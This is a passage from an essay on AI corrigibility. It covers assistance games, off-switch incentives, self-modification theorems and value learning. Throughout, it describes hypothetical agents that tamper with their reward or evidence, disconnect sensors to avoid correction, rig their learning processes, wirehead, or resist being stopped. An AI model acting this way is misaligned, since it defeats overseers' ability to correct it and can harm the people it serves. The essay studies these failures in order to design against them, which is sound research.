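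Inspection also complicates the off switch. A human who reads the robot's code may press the switch because of a worrying line that has nothing to do with the robot's proposal. In that case, the robot would be wrong to treat the press as evidence against the proposal.

### Evidence that travels through the world

Everitt and colleagues use a small grid to show why learning about θ is attractive. The user wants an agent to bring diamonds to a goal area, but the agent's reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Walking over the user's square corrects the function. Two other squares let the agent change the rewards for rocks and diamonds itself.

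An ordinary reward-maximiser sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. An agent that judges the future by its current reward function, and foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, avoids the user and gathers rocks. This is Omohundro's argument for goal stability applied to a bad goal. An agent that learns as in CIRL goes to the user as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds, if it knows that her correction is trustworthy.

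The designer has to supply that knowledge, as a rule for how probable each piece of evidence is under each θ. The robot can't check the rule against experience, because it never sees θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the rule from the assumption that people act more or less rationally. But Everitt and colleagues point out that evidence the agent has tampered with needn't look like rational behaviour.

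Suppose a robot hears Harriet through a microphone and initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that she wants the curtains open. It assumes that she says yes 90 per cent of the time if she does and 10 per cent of the time if she doesn't. A fault makes the microphone record "yes" whatever she says. After three recordings, the robot is 99.9 per cent sure that she wants them open. If its model had included a 10 per cent chance of exactly this fault, it would be only 88 per cent sure after three recordings and 68 per cent sure after twenty, because an unbroken run of yeses increasingly suggests a fault. Including faults in the model protects the robot only against those that its designer thought of.

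A robot with several sources of evidence can do better. Leike and colleagues describe a 2017 result by Everitt and others that applies to CIRL and similar frameworks, in which an agent learns about the value of situations other than its present one. Learning this way makes it easier for the agent to notice and discard a source that disagrees with the rest.

Everitt and colleagues also describe a design that doesn't need the designer's rule. The agent works out which reward function people would have given it if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as walking to the user and staying there, so its actual behaviour can't change the answer. But the agent has to understand how people revise the function, and the calculation may take a lot of computation.

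Human preferences are also part of the physical world. In CIRL, θ never changes, so the robot can't make its job easier by changing what people want. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people care only about taking the drug. A robot designed to satisfy whatever preferences people have at the time might hand it out.

### A prior stored in memory

The CIRL prior, P₀, is part of the rules of the game, but a real robot stores it as numbers in a memory chip, and damage to a few of them can cause an error that no amount of evidence will correct.

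Suppose the true θ has a prior probability of 0.001, and each day brings evidence that multiplies its odds by 4. After five days its probability is just over 50 per cent. If a fault changes the prior from 0.001 to 0, the probability stays at 0 forever, because updating only multiplies it. The update rule still works, and the robot has no evidence that anything is wrong unless it keeps a second copy or checks its memory.

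An agent can also damage itself through an ordinary action. In the whisky-and-gold task from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, an agent walks across a grid to a gold coin worth 50 points, losing a point at every step. On the way it can drink whisky and gain 5 points, but 90 per cent of its moves are random afterwards. It then usually loses far more than 5 points in extra steps before it reaches the gold.

Leike and colleagues trained two versions of a program called Rainbow on this task for a million steps each. One used Q-learning, which values each situation by the best policy available from there. The best policy after drinking is still to walk straight to the gold, so this version treated the whisky as 5 extra points with no downside and drank it. The other version used Sarsa, which values situations by the moves the program actually makes, including the random ones, and it learned to walk round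 the whisky.

A CIRL planner reasons like the Q-learning agent because it values each pair of policies assuming the robot will follow its own. In an assistance game, the equivalent of the whisky would be an action that helps the human a little but scrambles the robot's prior.

The task captures only a small part of embedding. The whisky changes only one number, the program can observe whether it has drunk any, and everything it has learned is stored safely outside the grid. Even so, Leike and colleagues wrote in 2017 that researchers had barely studied self-modification through actions whose effects the agent doesn't know in advance.

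### How far tiling models are embedded

Tiling theorems allow self-modification, but their agents are only partly embedded. Demski and colleagues fix the list of actions in advance, including the self-modifying ones, because the number of policies would otherwise keep growing. A robot with two actions and three possible observations has 2³ = 8 policies. Adding an action for switching to each of them gives it ten actions and therefore 10³ = 1,000 policies. Adding actions for switching to those gives it about a billion.

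The self-modifying actions edit the policy table directly, whereas a real agent would edit source code and have to work out how its behaviour would change. The edit an action makes also can't depend on the current policy. The model omits hardware, on the assumption that it runs the software faithfully.

The theorems also assume that every modification works. If the delivery robot's soldering iron slipped one time in a hundred, soldering could produce either of two policy tables. The robot's policy would then have no single effective policy, and Policy Fairness would no longer apply as stated.

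### When an idealisation does no harm

Every useful theorem leaves something out, so CIRL's defenders can fairly ask why embedding deserves special attention. Demski and Garrabrant have some sympathy with this. They argue that a model nobody could run can still explain something important about programs people can run, as Yudkowsky does with his perfect chess program.

But they think embedded agents face some problems different in kind from those AIXI solves. A robot with good enough hypotheses can approximate Bayesian updating, so a theorem about exact updating will be a useful guide. A better approximation, however, wouldn't tell the robot how to treat its own decision as one more fact about the world.

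Where the gap is a matter of degree, its importance depends on how much harm a failure could do. In the earlier off-switch example, a robot that waits for a perfect human is worth 6 to her. Suppose a fault has a one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting its program. If the worst it can then do is lose her 10, the robot is still worth about 5.98. If it could lose her 10,000, the robot is worth about −4, and she would be better off without it. Treating the agent as fixed is like treating Russell's slightly flexible beam as rigid, which is safe under a light load. The assumption suits a robot arm bolted to a factory floor much better than a machine that manages its own servers.

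### Recent models of embedded agents

The most direct recent work modifies AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe AIXI's policy as "fixed and not overwritten by anything that happens in the environment". They study a variant called joint AIXI, which expects the same kind of program to explain both its actions and its observations.

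Researchers had generally assumed that this variant would fail, and Wyeth and Hutter prove that it can. In their example, the reward simply copies the agent's last action, 0 for 0 and 1 for 1. A person would spot the pattern almost immediately, but for some sequences of actions, the probability joint AIXI assigns to the correct next reward keeps falling short of 1 by at least a fixed margin. This failure depends on the technicality that AIXI's probabilities may add up to less than 1, because the interaction might end. Rescaling them to add up to 1 lets the agent eventually learn to predict any deterministic environment, but whether this extends to environments with randomness is an open question. Wyeth and Hutter also chose the actions to produce the failure, and they don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose them itself.

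A second difficulty arises when two such agents meet. AIXI assumes that some program could generate its observations, at least approximately. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that this assumption and the guarantees that rest on it fail if the environment contains another AIXI. Assistance games have a similar structure, with a robot predicting a human who is predicting the robot.

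Researchers at MIRI addressed this in 2015 by giving AIXI a reflective oracle. The resulting agent belongs to the same class as the environments it considers, so it can reason about copies of itself. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, partly because a program can approximate a suitable oracle more closely the longer it runs. Another variant, Self-AIXI, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment, and plans only one step ahead.

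None of these AIXI variants is an assistant. They receive their reward as a number along with each observation, so there is no θ to learn and no human to defer to. Reflective AIXI also has unlimited computing power, so it has no use for a faster successor, and Wyeth and Hutter say it isn't clear how it would treat repeated self-improvement.

*MATS's Abram Demski*, a mentor profile from an AI safety training programme, describes Demski's ongoing work on a model where both humans and AI are limited reasoners. The model uses two logical inductors, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other progress in AI, to study when one should trust the other.

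## The argument that a self-rewriting assistant would keep its uncertainty

In a CIRL game, only learning can reduce the robot's uncertainty about θ, because no action in the game can directly change the robot's beliefs. A robot that can rewrite its program could also freeze its probabilities, swap its prior for a different one, or write "Harriet wants the aisle seat" into its memory as a certainty. Russell guessed that a robot working for Harriet would do none of these things and would pass its uncertainty on to any machine it built. A fairly good argument supports this, but only for one of three possible meanings of "keeping its uncertainty".

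### Doubt, update rule and deference

Keeping its uncertainty should not mean that the robot keeps its present degree of doubt. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* describes the machine as initially uncertain about human preferences, with human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about them. The uncertainty is initial because the machine should reduce it as it learns. If Robbie has watched Harriet choose an aisle seat on forty flights and still gives "she wants the aisle" a probability of 0.5, it is not learning from her behaviour as it should.

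The phrase might instead mean the prior and update rule, which together determine what the robot would believe given any evidence. A robot can keep both while becoming almost certain.

The off-switch robot shows how learning differs from editing. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to its action being good. If the human is perfectly rational, the robot expects a go-ahead with probability 0.6, which would raise its probability to 1, and a press of the switch with probability 0.4, which would lower it to 0. The average of these later probabilities is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. In every Bayesian update, this average equals the starting probability, so the robot can expect to become more certain without expecting its probability to rise or fall on average. An edit that sets the probability to 1 whatever the human does raises the average to 1, so it isn't learning, even though it may leave the robot's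 memory looking the same as a real go-ahead would.

In the remaining sense, keeping uncertainty means continuing to defer to the human, and a robot can stop deferring without any change to its prior or update rule. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) gives the example of an assistant, Rob, who may book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice's answer is always right, deferring to it is worth 40.5. If her answer is wrong 2 per cent of the time, deferring is worth about 39.7, and Rob does better by booking without asking.

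Rob still has no reason to avoid hearing Alice's answer. Listening before deciding for himself is worth 40, the same as booking at once, because he would book whatever she said. Neth points out that a robot that defers does more than learn, because it also gives up the option of going ahead after hearing "no". The argument for keeping uncertainty is about learning, so it concerns the prior and update rule.

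### Six premises

No published theorem that states the conclusion for assistance games has come to light. One can assemble an argument, though, from the definition of the game, a 1967 result about the value of information and a 2016 theorem about self-modification. It has six premises:

1. The robot ranks possible successors by the payoff it expects from them, using its current beliefs about θ.
2. θ is a fact about the human, and no edit to the robot changes it.
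3. The human's behaviour carries information about θ.
4. The robot can predict what each successor would do.
5. The world responds to what the robot does, and not to the text of its program.
6. Keeping the prior and the update rule costs nothing.

If all six conditions hold, the robot never expects to gain by replacing its prior or update rule. It expects to lose if the replacement has some chance of leading to a worse decision.

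The second and third premises come from the definition of the assistance game. The definition doesn't cover the others, which describe how the robot reasons about its own program and what sort of world it lives in. Each of these other premises can fail, some in ordinary situations.

### Why learning beats a frozen belief

I. J. Good, the mathematician who predicted that machines would design ever better machines, also proved that free information never lowers a rational agent's expected utility. His 1967 note addressed the old puzzle of why anyone should gather more evidence before acting. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024), Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and Hosiasson had published an early version of the argument in 1931.

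Let U(a, θ) be the payoff of action a if the human's preferences are θ, and let E stand for a piece of evidence that the agent might receive. An agent that decides now expects

max over a of Σ P(θ) · U(a, θ), summed over θ.

An agent that waits for the evidence expects

Σ P(E) · [max over a of Σ P(θ | E) · U(a, θ)], with the outer sum over the possible pieces of evidence.

Good's theorem is that the second quantity is at least as large as the first. Whatever the evidence is, the agent can still choose its current best action, a₀, after seeing it, so its best choice at that point is at least as good as a₀. The average value of a₀ over all the possible evidence is its value now. The agent therefore can't expect to do worse by waiting, and it expects to do better if some possible evidence would make another action better than a₀.

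For the robot, deciding now corresponds to building a successor with frozen beliefs. The successor would get the same go-aheads and switch presses as the unedited robot, but they wouldn't affect what it does. By Good's theorem, the robot can't gain by freezing its beliefs.

### Why no other rule does better

Freezing is only one possible edit. A successor might start from a bolder prior, overreact to every frown, or treat "no" as "yes". Brown's *Conditionalization and Expected Utility* (1976) covers these cases with a more general theorem about conditionalization, the philosophers' name for Bayesian updating. As *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) states the result, an agent choosing how its future self will respond to evidence always expects to do at least as well by conditionalizing as by any other rule.

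The proof is short:

1. After evidence E, the unedited robot takes the action with the highest expected payoff according to P(θ | E). Call this action a*(E).
2. A successor with some other program takes an action a(E), which may or may not be the same. According to P(θ | E), it can't have a higher expected payoff than a*(E), since a*(E) was the best available.
3. This is true for every E. Weighting each case by P(E) and adding them up gives the robot's present expectation for each program, and the unedited program's total is at least as high.

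Line 2 also applies to a successor with a different prior, because to the robot making the choice, that successor is just another way of turning evidence into actions.

This theorem is about a plan that an agent makes before the evidence arrives. Pettigrew (2019), in *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?*, distinguishes such plans from how an agent actually updates once it knows the evidence. A person can endorse a plan and later ignore it. The gap is smaller for a robot choosing a successor, because the plan is a program that the successor will run unless something breaks.

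The argument can be repeated at every step. Suppose the robot sees evidence E on Monday and F on Tuesday. Updating on E and then on F gives the same probabilities as updating on both at once. So on Tuesday morning, the robot's beliefs are the ones its original prior assigned to this situation, and it has the same reason to keep the rule as it had on Monday. The reasoning also applies to a successor's successor, as a tiling result requires, provided each machine in the chain satisfies the premises.

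### What the theorems about learning assume

Several of the six premises come from the conditions of Good's proof, which London and Mohseni (2025) list in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*. Evidence must be free. The agent's choices must not alter the probabilities of the facts it is trying to learn about. The agent must be dynamically consistent, which roughly means that its later choices are the ones it would now want to make. Its prior must be an ordinary one whose probabilities add up to 1, even across infinitely many possibilities.

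Premise 6 extends the requirement that evidence be free to the machinery for using it. Premise 4 is close to an unstated condition that the philosopher Brian Skyrms found in Good's proof. Neth quotes him as writing that the decision-maker must not only be a Bayesian but know "that he will act as one". If the robot thought it might misread the human's answer tomorrow, it could reasonably prefer not to hear it.

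Good assumed that an agent becomes certain of the evidence it receives, but this condition can be relaxed. A robot may hear Harriet's answer only well enough to be 80 per cent sure that it was "yes". Richard Jeffrey devised a way to update in such cases. The agent works out what it would believe after a definite "yes" and after a definite "no", then averages the two with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, proves that free information still never lowers expected utility for an agent that updates in this way.

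London and Mohseni extend the idea from learning facts to working out one's own values. In their example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange. Dividing it looks like a compromise until they notice that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. They prove that pausing to draw such distinctions has positive expected utility under fairly general conditions. The main condition is that an option's present value equals the average of the values the agent expects to give it after reflection.

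An assistant's list of possible preferences can also be too coarse. Robbie might value "a window seat" at 5 but suspect that a seat in the shade is worth 8 and a seat in the sun is worth 2. The average is still 5, but if Robbie finds out which seat is which, he can book the one worth 8. The theorem concerns an agent's own values, so it applies to an assistant only by analogy, but it suggests that a good successor should keep the ability to revise its list of hypotheses as well as their probabilities.

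### The off-switch game with a rewrite option

In the original off-switch example, an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and the human never errs. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and waiting for her decision is worth 6. Suppose the robot can also, before it starts, replace itself with a successor that is certain the action is good.

If the successor acts at once, the action will be good 60 per cent of the time, so the expected value of this edit is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. The unedited robot would wait, which has an expected value of 6. The robot declines the edit because it would lower the expected value by 4.

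Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a robot that is certain of its action is indifferent between acting and waiting for a human who makes no mistakes, so the successor might still ask. If it does, she will stop the bad actions and the result is 6, which means the edit does no harm but gains the robot nothing. If waiting has any cost, or if there is any chance that she will make a mistake, the successor prefers to act, and the edit again leaves the robot with 2.

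Suppose she errs 10 per cent of the time. The table below lists some possible successors, each of which assigns a different probability to the action being good. The last column gives the value of each edit as judged by the robot deciding whether to make it, which assigns a probability of 0.6.

| Successor's probability | What the successor does | Value to the present robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (no edit) | Waits for the human | 5 |
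| 0.8 | Waits for the human | 5 |
| 0.95 | Acts at once | 2 |
| 1 | Acts at once | 2 |
| 0.05 | Switches itself off | 0 |

No edit beats leaving the program alone, as Brown's theorem requires. But the successor with a prior of 0.8 does equally well, because in this game it behaves the same way as the original. The argument therefore doesn't show that the robot will keep its exact prior, which might drift to 0.8 for no reason.

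Ties become rarer when the robot expects a wider range of decisions. Suppose that on one day in a hundred the human is tired and errs 30 per cent of the time, and that the robot can tell which days these are. On those days the unedited robot would still wait for her, but the successor at 0.8 would act without her. The present robot values waiting at 3 and acting at 2, so the edit lowers the expected value by an average of 0.01 a day, which gives the robot a reason to refuse it. An assistant with thousands of different decisions ahead of it can make few changes to its prior that will never affect the outcome.

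The example also shows why premise 3 is necessary, since the robot's uncertainty is worth keeping only because someone may resolve it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an agent that cannot learn more about its reward can replace its uncertainty with the average and behave exactly as before. If lightning worked the switch and the human had no say, the robot could delete its beliefs, write down that the action is worth 2, and lose nothing.

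### Three ways to judge an edit

The last column of the table depends on whose beliefs the robot uses. The successor that is certain would value acting at 10. If the robot judged each edit by how satisfied its successor would be, it would always choose certainty. If it didn't realise the edit would change its behaviour, it would see no difference between the options.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, study these mistakes in a general model. Each of the agent's actions has two parts:

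aₜ = (ǎₜ, πₜ₊₁),

where ǎₜ is what the agent does in the world and πₜ₊₁ is the program that will choose its next action. Naming the current program again means no modification. In a second version of the model, the agent chooses its next utility function and leaves the program to follow from it. Both versions let the agent make practically any modification at any time, so if such an agent leaves itself alone, it does so by choice.

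Their running example is a chess program that plays through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. The interface has a bug. If the program types a certain command, its utility function becomes "return 1", which gives every situation the highest possible score. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent:

- A *hedonistic* agent scores future events with the utility function it will have at the time. It types the command, since its future self will be delighted with any position on the board. If it values each later step at 0.9 times the one before, it expects a total of 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, and no other course of action can beat that.
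- An *ignorant* agent scores the future with its present utility function, but it predicts the future as though its present program will always be in charge. It imagines typing the command and then winning just as many games as before. The command looks neither good nor bad, so the agent might type it by accident.
- A *realistic* agent uses its present utility function and correctly predicts what the new program would do. It sees that a program content with every position will play badly and win less often, so it doesn't type the command.

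Everitt and colleagues connect the hedonistic agent's failure with ordinary reinforcement learning, where an agent optimises whatever score it is getting at each step. In the worst outcome, the agent's only goal is to survive and keep receiving its corrupted score, which could make it difficult to stop.

They prove that a realistic agent makes only harmless changes to itself. If its first program is optimal, every program it later adopts will also choose optimal actions, as judged by the original utility function. The reasoning is similar to Brown's. If a new program would choose badly after something the agent might observe, adopting it has a lower expected value than keeping the old one, so an optimal agent won't adopt it. Bill Hibbard had shown in 2012 that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself, but this is also true of ignorant agents, which may still damage themselves. The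 newer theorem covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent.

Premises 1 and 4 together amount to requiring that the robot be realistic. An assistance game does not guarantee this. Everitt and colleagues observe that agents are typically ignorant when they are built on the assumption that their actions can't affect the agents themselves, and a CIRL robot is built on that assumption. Adding a rewrite action to CIRL without changing how the robot plans would make the robot indifferent to whether it keeps its prior. To make it realistic, its designers would have to change how it plans and give it an accurate model of how each edit changes its later behaviour.

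Some programs satisfy neither premise. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) gives the example of a coding agent that edits a program until the visible tests pass. The agent ranks changes by test score, without using beliefs about what its user wants.

Premise 5 also has a counterpart in the theorem. Everitt and colleagues assume *modification independence*: once the agent's outward actions are fixed, neither the utility function nor the agent's predictions about the world depend on which edits it has made to itself. This closely resembles Policy Fairness in the tiling theorems. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) keeps the assumption but allows the agent to be imperfectly rational. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) states part of it more simply, requiring that the reward function not itself endorse self-modification. For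 an assistant, the full assumption means that Harriet cares about what the robot does for her and has no separate preference about its code.

### Applying the theorem to an assistant

The 2016 theorem is about an agent that knows its utility function, whereas an assistance robot doesn't know θ. But the robot does know its prior, and it can use this to build a function of the required kind. Let h be the history of everything the robot has done and observed up to some point, and define

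ū(h) = Σ P(θ | h) · R(h; θ), summed over θ.

This is the reward the robot would expect the human to have received, given the history h. It depends only on h, so the robot can compute it without knowing θ. Maximising the expected total of ū is the same as maximising the expected total of the true reward, because the average of the robot's later estimates equals its present one. If the rewards are bounded, one can also rescale them to run from 0 to 1, as the theorem requires.

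In the off-switch game with a perfect human, the history "asked, she allowed it, acted" scores 10, "asked, she pressed the switch" scores 0, and "acted without asking" scores 2. A realistic robot with these scores waits, and it adopts only successors that would do equally well. The robot now judges successors by a function that includes its original prior, so it doesn't use a successor's new prior to evaluate that successor.

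This gives the conclusion when the human follows a fixed policy that depends on θ and on what she has seen. The full CIRL game is harder because the human chooses her policy with the robot's policy in mind. If she could see that the robot had rewritten itself, and she behaved differently as a result, modification independence would fail.

The theorem is about what successors do, and a successor can do the right thing without holding any probabilities. In the off-switch game, the program "ask, then act if she allows it" does as well as a Bayesian with a prior over θ. The theorem therefore gives the robot a reason to preserve how its behaviour depends on evidence, but not necessarily its probabilities. A short list of instructions can replace a prior for a single decision, but an assistant facing many unfamiliar decisions would need an enormous list. Keeping the prior and the update rule is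 the obvious way to get the same behaviour from a program of reasonable size.

Everitt and colleagues add that the guarantee covers only the situations that the agent's choices can lead to. A successor may behave badly in situations that the current agent would never enter. Suppose an assistant always asks before it deletes a file. It could adopt a successor that asks just as reliably but would ignore any complaint about a file it had deleted without asking. The assistant would calculate that the change loses nothing, since the situation never arises. But the change would matter if a fault caused the successor to delete a file without asking.

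### Why θ has to stay outside the robot

Everitt and colleagues warn that their result can be a problem for machines that learn values. If a machine learns by having its utility function change over time, a realistic version of it will have an incentive to turn itself into a machine that doesn't learn. This is the difficulty Armstrong described. It seems to contradict the conclusion about assistants, but the two cases differ in premise 2.

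Two hypothetical kitchen robots will hear tomorrow whether Harriet wants tea or coffee. Both think there is a 60 per cent chance that she will say tea. The first robot's utility function counts cups of tea, but its designers have arranged for her answer to replace this with a function that counts cups of whichever drink she names. If the robot leaves its microphone on, there is a 40 per cent chance that it will spend tomorrow making coffee, which its present function scores at zero, so its expected score is 0.6. It disconnects the microphone instead, because it will then make tea for certain and score 1.

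The second robot has a utility function that scores 1 if Harriet gets the drink she prefers and 0 if she doesn't. If it disconnects its microphone, it will make tea and expect a score of 0.6. If it listens, it expects 1, so it keeps the microphone connected.

If neither robot had access to its own microphone, both would listen tomorrow and then make the right drink. They differ in whether Harriet's answer changes the robot's goal or tells it something about a goal it already has. An assistance robot is of the second kind, because its payoff depends on what Harriet likes to drink, and rewriting the robot doesn't change that. Omohundro's argument for goal stability therefore favours learning in this case, since the robot protects its goal and can serve that goal better by finding out more.

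### Priors that endorse themselves

Yudkowsky reached a similar conclusion about priors without referring to assistance games. In *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* (2016), he gives this name to any way in which self-modifying AIs can differ while each prefers to stay as it is. His main example is the utility function, illustrated by Gandhi and the murder pill. He says that Bayesian priors are also "by default consistent under reflection", because a Bayesian wants its copies to have either the same prior or a version of it updated on evidence.

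The remark fits the distinction between an agent's doubt and the rule it uses to update that doubt. A copy with an updated prior has less doubt than the original had at the start, but it got there by following the original's rule. Yudkowsky states this without proof. Brown's theorem is a good candidate for that proof, provided its premises hold about prediction, cost and the world not responding to the program's text.

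Yudkowsky treats this stability mainly as a warning. If a self-improving AI can't beat people at poker or crashes when it sees a picture of a dolphin, it will probably fix the problem as it becomes more capable, since the problem gets in the way of its goals. It has no such reason to fix a prior that its designers would consider mistaken, because it uses that same prior to decide what needs fixing.

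In a comment on the page, Christiano agrees that such features don't correct themselves, but proposes that designers build a system that defers to human judgement about its prior and decision theory as well as about values. The system would treat its starting settings as temporary and adopt the ones that people would endorse after thinking about them. He expects this to be easier than working out the correct settings in advance, since a system that can defer to people about values already has most of what it needs to defer to them about priors.

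An assistance robot could be built along these lines without giving up the argument for keeping its update rule. Its designers would have to give it hypotheses about which prior people would endorse, and specify how people's comments count as evidence about them. When Harriet said that the robot was far too confident about hotels, it would lower its confidence because its existing rule counted her remark as evidence. If the rule gave her remarks no weight, the robot would expect no benefit from adding a rule that did.

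## Cases in which the assistant would edit its uncertainty away

A robot that meets all six premises never expects to gain by replacing its prior or its update rule. When a premise fails, it may expect to gain a lot. Designers cause some of these failures by how they write the robot's goal, and could avoid them by writing it differently. Others arise because a real robot runs on limited hardware and people can look inside it.

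### Acting on a single best guess

The simplest way to build a learning assistant is to store one estimate of θ, have the robot act as though it were true, and let engineers replace it when they learn more. The kitchen robot that disconnected its microphone to keep making tea works this way. It thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that Harriet wants coffee, but it uses that figure only to predict how her answer would change its behaviour, and ignores it when valuing tea. This violates the premise that the robot ranks successors by its full beliefs about θ. The other kitchen robot averages over both of Harriet's possible preferences, so it keeps listening. Better foresight makes a best-guess robot more likely to resist correction, because a robot that couldn't predict the effect of an update would have no reason to block it.

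Averaging doesn't help if the robot judges its future choices by today's probabilities. The LessWrong post *value learners and wireheading* describes a drone that has to deliver a sandwich and doesn't know whether its customer is at home or at work. Suppose a correct delivery is worth 1 and finding out where the customer is subtracts 0.1. If the drone scores every delivery with its present 50-50 probabilities, the sandwich is worth 0.5 wherever it goes, and finding out lowers the total to 0.4. If it scores each delivery with the probabilities it will have when it makes that delivery, finding out raises the total to 0.9. A drone using the first method would be willing to delete its ability to look the customer up.

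### Influencing what one learns

Even an agent that judges the future by its later probabilities can go wrong if its own actions affect those probabilities. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) illustrates this with an agent that can either bake one cake or kill three people, and thinks it equally likely that it should produce cakes or deaths. If it doesn't ask which, it kills three people, for an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks and thinks either answer equally likely, it expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it asks.

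If the agent has worked out that the answer would be "cake", asking is worth 1, because it would then bake one cake. Not asking is worth 1.5, because its designers made its values stay at 50-50 until somebody tells it the answer. The agent therefore avoids the question and kills three people. If it could make three cakes or cause one death, it would instead try to get someone to say "cake", and would give up some utility to do so.

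In Bayesian updating, the average of an agent's later probabilities equals its present one. Armstrong makes this a requirement on values too, and calls it conservation of expected ethics. Let C(u) mean that u is the correct utility function. Then for every u and every action a,

E[P(C(u) | a)] = P(C(u)).

No action may change where the agent expects its probabilities to end up on average.

Armstrong shows that this still leaves a gap. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing or one of the other, and will find out which is easier before it acts. If it learns nothing about values, it makes three of the easy thing and expects 1.5. If a reliable source tells it that the right thing is the hard one, it makes one of that and scores 1. It would rather not hear this, even though the news leaves the average probability of "cake" at one half. The equation therefore has to hold given any fact h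 as well:

E[P(C(u) | h, a)] = P(C(u) | h).

An agent that satisfies this condition and judges its future acts by its future values has no reason to avoid free information about facts, values or both. Armstrong didn't know how to build such an agent in general, and wondered whether the condition was too strong to be useful.

He also offers a cruder design that pays the agent compensation for a change of values. When an authorised signal replaces utility function u with v, the agent's score becomes

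v − E(v | the change happens) + E(u | the change fails),

plus a constant left over from earlier changes. Suppose a robot expects 6 points if it goes on making tea, and 9 by its new function if it switches to coffee. After the switch, it scores its coffee points minus 9 plus 6, so it expects 6 either way. It has no reason to block the signal or to bring it about.

But indifference gives the robot no reason to maintain its learning machinery. As Armstrong notes, it might let that machinery decay, or build helpers that lack it. If deleting the part that receives the signal saved a little electricity, the robot would delete it. It would also ruin any amount of future coffee for a slightly better cup of tea now.

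### When a learning process cannot be rigged

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives exact conditions for safe learning of this kind. It defines a learning process as a rule that assigns a probability to each reward function, given the complete history of what the agent did and saw. Its example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor, whichever a parent recommends. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1, because banking is easier to do well at. The child's rule never changes, but whether it meets the conditions for safe learning depends on what the child believes about the parents.

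| What the child believes | What choosing a parent does | The process is |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, with either answer equally likely | Nothing, since both would reveal the same fact | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | May change the answer, but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Fixes the answer | Riggable |

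A process is *unriggable* if the average reward function that the agent expects to end up with is the same whatever it does. It is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on the environment μ, and the agent's history merely tells it which environment it is in:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h), summed over μ.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and the converse is nearly true. With enough possible environments, any unriggable process has the same optimal behaviour as some uninfluenceable one, although the uninfluenceable one may have to learn about odd mixtures of rewards, such as one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

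An agent with a riggable process will give up reward to get the answer it wants. Suppose asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 whichever career the child ends up in. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 available from asking the father, even though asking her is worse for both a banker and a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that, for any riggable process, one can relabel the rewards so that, in some situation, the agent's best policy is certain to do worse than an alternative by every reward function it might learn. An agent with an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice.

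An agent can still gain by manipulating an unriggable process. In one example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to win for its own side. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward rule so that it is rewarded when the other side wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half under either rule, so the process is unriggable. The agent reverses the rule anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

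Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents by Q-learning on a small grid, with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a parent on either side. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. In one version, both parents would say "doctor" if asked. The agent learned to walk straight to the money without asking, because its reward stayed an even mixture of the two careers until it heard an answer. It scored 4.9 by that mixture, but −0.1 by the doctor's reward. This agent kept its uncertainty to avoid being corrected, so a robot that remains unsure isn't necessarily open to correction.

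When the parents' answers were independent, the agent asked the father because he was nearer, and expected 5.2. The experimenters had decided that the mother's answer was correct, and by that standard the agent got only 2.45.

CIRL avoids all this because θ is fixed before play begins and the robot's history is only evidence about it. A designer can easily lose this property. Suppose a household robot's goal is to do whatever its preference file lists on Friday. It can earn 10 points folding towels but only 2 cleaning the oven, so on Monday it writes "towels" in the file and deletes any program that would change the entry. If its goal were to do what Harriet wants, with the file as evidence, an entry it wrote itself would not be evidence of what she wants, and it would leave the program alone.

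The remedy of asking what people would have said under a fixed, harmless policy works for any learning process. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with an envelope. An agent told to maximise whatever reward someone writes in the envelope during the next hour will write its own, but it gains nothing by writing if it is told to maximise the reward that someone would have written had nobody switched it on. Everitt and Hutter (2016) instead consider agents that treat a reward signal as evidence about a utility function. They restrict the agent's actions by a condition on its beliefs, which removes the incentive to tamper with the signal, so nobody has to list the forbidden kinds of tampering.

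Best guesses and riggable learning are therefore design choices, but avoiding them has a drawback. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To make the process uninfluenceable, designers have to settle beforehand what counts as evidence, including what "asking" and "parent" mean. They then cannot fix a mistake in that definition unless they also described in advance how people would correct it.

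### When updating is expensive

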